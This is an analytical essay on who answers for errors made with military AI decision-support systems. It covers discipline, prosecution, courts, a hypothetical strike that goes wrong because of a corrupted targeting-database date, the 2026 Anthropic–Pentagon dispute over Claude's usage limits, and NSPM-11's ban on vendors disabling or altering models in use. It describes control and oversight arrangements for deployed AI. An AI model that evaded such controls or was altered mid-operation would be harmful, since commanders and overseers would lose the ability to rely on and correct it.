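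The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936 without a parliamentary vote and can revise it the same way. Parliament has no vote on targeting doctrine either. National representatives on a NATO standardisation board approved the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which took effect with a letter from NATO's standardisation office. But the British government publishes that doctrine on its website, while the American department has not released its own 2026 edition. Members of Parliament can read the text and question ministers about it in public, and a select committee can call officials to explain how it applies to an AI-DSS. They could do this within weeks of a bad strike because it doesn't require a bill.

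## What happens when the rules are broken?

There appears to be no public record of a penalty for breaking a rule on AI decision support systems. Commanders, prosecutors, inspectors, Congress and courts could respond to a breach, but most of them would need records that only the military holds. Many of the rules are also policies that nobody outside the chain of command can enforce. The most visible penalty in a 2026 dispute over rules for military AI was against a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. The Department of Defense moved to exclude the company after it refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude.

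### Why a breach of policy need not break the law

Staff who estimated the damage from a 100-day-old image of the hypothetical warehouse without a commander's extension would break the 90-day limit in the 2015 American rules. But they would not break the law of war if the building did hold ammunition and they had taken all feasible precautions. A colonel could also follow every instruction on images, estimates and legal advice and still break the law of war, by letting the strike go ahead after learning that the building was a furniture store.

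A breach of policy can still have legal consequences inside the forces. American military law makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order or regulation, or to neglect a duty. But a prosecutor must prove breach of a precise duty, which is fairly easy if an officer approved a target without a required signature and very hard if the charge is that the officer was not "traceable" enough. The breach may also be evidence of a violation of the law of war, because a military that tells its staff to get a recent image will struggle to argue that getting one wasn't feasible.

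Outsiders have much less recourse when the broken rule is a policy. For example, the text of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 specifies that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government. If the department skipped the testing that Trump ordered in the memorandum and a strike then hit a clinic, the patients could not use the memorandum to sue over the missing tests.

### Who can act, and what they need to know

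| Means | Who can start it | What they must find out | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military discipline | A commander, often after an investigation | Which order or duty someone breached | Anything from a reprimand to prison after a court-martial |
| War-crimes prosecution | Military, national or international prosecutors | What the accused did, knew and intended | Prison |
| Command responsibility | The same prosecutors | What crimes subordinates committed, and what the commander knew and failed to do | Prison |
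| State responsibility | Usually the injured state | Whether the other state broke international law | An end to the breach, an apology or compensation |
| Inspectors general and auditors | The inspectors, sometimes after a complaint or a request from Congress | Whether staff followed the rules, and whether the rules work | Findings, recommendations and referrals to prosecutors |
| Legislature | Committees, or a whole chamber | What the department did and why | Subpoenas, hearings, funding limits and new laws |
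| Courts | Someone with a legal right to sue | Whether the defendant broke a law that the court can apply | Compensation, or an order to act or stop |

Military discipline is the quickest of these, since a commander can reprimand an officer without a trial. It is also the least independent, because the general who decides whether to punish a colonel for a hurried approval may have set the pace that caused it.

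War-crimes prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind, and international tribunals have differed over whether recklessness is enough. An honest mistake about the facts is usually a defence. The International Criminal Court can normally act only if the accused's country or the country where the crime took place is a member, and neither the United States nor Iran is one.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. The Cove bases its proposed reviews of AI-assisted strikes on this doctrine, citing Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a war crime, which excludes errors made by software and mistakes such as a wrong database entry. In those cases,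 a prosecutor would have to show what the commander personally did wrong.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces as a whole, so a claim against it does not require identifying a guilty individual. Finding somewhere to bring the claim is difficult, because an international court can usually hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its authority.

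Inspectors general can look at hundreds of strikes together, so they are well suited to finding out whether staff check database dates. They cannot punish anyone, though, and the defence secretary may block some of their inquiries on national security grounds. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can recommend changes but not order them.

American courts rarely judge military strikes abroad. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed their case as a political question. The owners of a wrongly bombed warehouse would probably fare no better. Courts in some other countries are more open to such claims. In 2022 a Dutch court found the Netherlands liable for a 2007 air strike on a residential compound in Afghanistan because the state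 had not adequately shown why it considered the compound a military target. A military that keeps no record of its reasons could lose a similar case even if those reasons were good.

### Who is to blame for a hidden data error?

Developers build an AI-DSS, analysts prepare the target folder, advisers such as lawyers comment on it, and a commander approves the strike. Each can make a small, seemingly excusable mistake, and together these mistakes can kill people. Critics call the result an accountability gap. In a well-known 2007 version of the argument, about autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it can be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander for what the machine chose, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

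The usual reply is that the commander remains answerable, because an AI-DSS only gives advice and armies have always expected commanders to answer for decisions based on other people's work. A colonel who relies on a scout's report cannot blame the scout for everything that follows, and the same should apply to a colonel who relies on software.

Suppose the ammunition left the warehouse in 2023 and a furniture company moved in. In April 2026 a contractor transferred the targeting database to a new system, and a fault replaced the date on every old entry with the date of the transfer. The screen now shows that someone checked the warehouse last month. The satellite images show lorries that could be military, and the enemy supply officer whose calls were intercepted happened to live nearby. The analyst, the lawyer and the colonel all read the folder with reasonable care, the colonel approves,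 and the strike kills three furniture workers on a night shift.

Probably nobody has committed a crime. The contractor's engineer made the decisive mistake but had no idea it would lead to an attack on this building. The analyst and the lawyer relied on a date they had no reason to doubt. A court would judge the colonel on the information reasonably available at the time, which pointed to an ammunition store. The critics are therefore right about the gap in criminal punishment.

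The colonel still has to explain the decision, and a superior can ask whether newer images were available or remove the colonel from command. The United States might also owe compensation. If a feasible check, such as comparing fifty transferred entries with the originals, would have revealed the fault, the failure to do it could count against the state even if no single person was responsible for it. But blaming only the colonel would punish someone who could hardly have found the fault, and it would not correct the other entries.

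The answer changes if an analyst had reported the strange dates to the database office a week earlier, because someone there then neglected a warning. If a written rule names the officer in charge of the database and sets a deadline for handling such reports, a commander can discipline that officer without having to prove a war crime. Without the rule, everyone in the office can say it was someone else's job. Much of the accountability gap therefore comes from unassigned duties. The same fault could have misled an analyst working from a printed list, but the AI-DSS makes matters worse because it can spread the fault to hundreds of nominations in a morning and hide how much the false date affected each ranking.

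### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract lets a civilian company set some of the rules for military AI. The contract can limit how the customer uses a model or require the supplier to report faults. But normally only the parties can enforce it, so the furniture workers' families could not rely on a clause that the military had ignored.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

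In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the department and others, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

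The two limits would probably not have restricted most AI-DSS. If Claude ranked the warehouse ninth and a colonel then decided whether to attack it, that would not be autonomous warfare in the ordinary sense. So even if Anthropic had won the argument over its terms, checking AI-generated nominations would still have been left to the military.

The department's case rests on who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said the company had wanted officers to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. That arrangement would work poorly during a missile attack. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He objected that one of the company's executives had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation.

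Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company set the limits because it knew how the models fail, not because it doubted the department's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also told officials that the company had no objection to the use its executive had asked about.

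Both sides have a reasonable position on the contract itself. Elected governments should decide how their forces fight, and a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The ordinary solution would have been for the department to buy from someone else. The lawsuits are about the much harsher measures it took instead.

### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the statute on supply chain risks. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had secret access to its deployed models. Lin noted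 that Michael had written to the company "we are very close here" the day after the designation. She accepted that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September. It voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude in its information systems posed a security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the same court was reluctant to manage the supply of AI during a war when it refused to suspend the designation in April.

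The courts disagreed partly because the statutes were different, but they also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found violations of the First and Fifth Amendments, while the majority in Washington concluded that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the California ruling. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act, while Lin's ruling stands against the wider ban.

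### Why a vendor may not see how its model is used

A company can enforce a usage limit only if it learns of a breach. Anthropic supplies a finished model to the department or to a contractor, which runs it on government systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the prompts, and cannot access, change or shut down the model after supplying it. The military version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic does not receive the scores, and they cannot block anything.

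Secrecy is an obvious reason for this arrangement, since a list of prompts about enemy warehouses could reveal the next day's targets. But even a company with access to every prompt would not know how the military used the results. A request to rank sixty buildings by signs of stored ammunition looks the same whether a colonel later studies the result for ten minutes or a drone attacks the top five without anyone's approval. To know which happened, the company would need the military's log.

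An independent inspector with a security clearance could check samples of that log and tell the company only whether the military had kept to the terms. This would keep the targets secret while helping to enforce the limit. The department would have to agree to the inspections in the contract, which seems unlikely after this dispute.

### What NSPM-11 requires of vendors

Trump signed NSPM-11 while both lawsuits were under way. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, had no doubt that the dispute with Anthropic had prompted the memo's terms for vendors. Freedberg (2026) reported that other experts agreed in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

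Trump ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that their personnel depend on. Nobody may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means".

He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The instruction also covers subcontractors. Agencies can terminate a contract for default, which means the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no failure. An agency head may grant an exception of up to a year for essential needs and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

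Freedberg describes the rule on ending contracts as covering any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, but the text is less clear. A usage limit that a company cannot technically enforce does not obviously give it the "capability to prevent use", although a right to end the contract after a breach might. The memorandum also requires a repeated pattern, so a single refusal to sign a new clause may not be enough. Companies that depend on government work may still avoid restricting use rather than risk finding out whether the rule applies to them.

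The ban on remote shutdowns is sensible for an AI-DSS, since a sudden shutdown could also remove warnings about protected sites. The rule on modifications could help too, because the government will at least know when a model changes and can test it again. But if the vendor discovers that its latest model mistakes clinics for barracks, it can only warn the department, not withdraw the model, and NSPM-11 sets no deadline for acting on the warning. A contract could require the vendor to report a serious fault within a day and the department to record its response.

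### What Congress asked for, and what it received

Since the Iran campaign began, members of Congress have sent many questions and received few public answers. On 12 March, 121 House members asked Hegseth what part AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations. They also asked whether Maven had identified the school in Minab as a target and, if so, whether "a human verif[ied] the accuracy of this target", as quoted by Common Dreams. They wanted replies by 20 March, according to NBC News. Forty-six senators sent a separate letter about the strike, with a deadline of 18 March.

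Other requests followed:

- In April, senators asked about cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, which they put at more than 90 percent in the combatant commands, according to the Office of Sen. Van Hollen.
- In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Minab investigation, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported.
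- In September, three senators called for investigations of reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

House members wrote again on 8 October, after a strike reportedly killed five civilians at a wedding in Kuhestak. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), they complained that the department had still not publicly accepted responsibility for Minab or released its findings. They added that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk from more than thirty staff to seven, and that Central Command reportedly had one full-time employee left on this work. Officials do not appear to have replied publicly to the March questions about Maven, although they may have answered some in classified briefings.

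One reason is that nobody has to answer a letter. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls the committees, and the senators who signed the March letter all belonged to the Democratic caucus, which was then in the minority. Congress has more leverage when it withholds money. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) reports frustration in both parties and says the Senate's draft defence bill would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over details of the Minab strike. It is unconfirmed whether the negotiated bill keeps that limit.

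A determined secretary could put up with a travel limit. Congress could instead withhold money for the system's expansion until the department explained how staff check the targets Maven nominates. That would put more pressure on the people who run Maven, but it could also delay improvements, so officials would have to be able to meet the condition within weeks.

### Has anyone been punished?

Nobody appears to have been publicly punished for breaking a rule on AI-DSS. Punishments may have happened privately, because the military often doesn't disclose reprimands and other minor penalties. The lack of public cases may also reflect how few binding rules on AI-DSS exist.

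Earlier strikes suggest how the US military might respond to violations. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military found that some of its personnel had violated the rules of engagement and the law of war, but it did not consider the attack a war crime because they had not known that the building was a hospital. It disciplined 16 people with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, and brought no criminal charges. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, an investigator found that people had misinterpreted intelligence but found no violation of the law, and the Defense Department punished nobody.

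An error that passes through an AI-DSS would probably lead to a similar result, and even more people could say they relied on someone else's work. The department could make the outcome easier to judge, without naming anyone, by publishing the number of investigations each year in which an AI-DSS handled the target, the rules investigators found broken, and the action commanders took.
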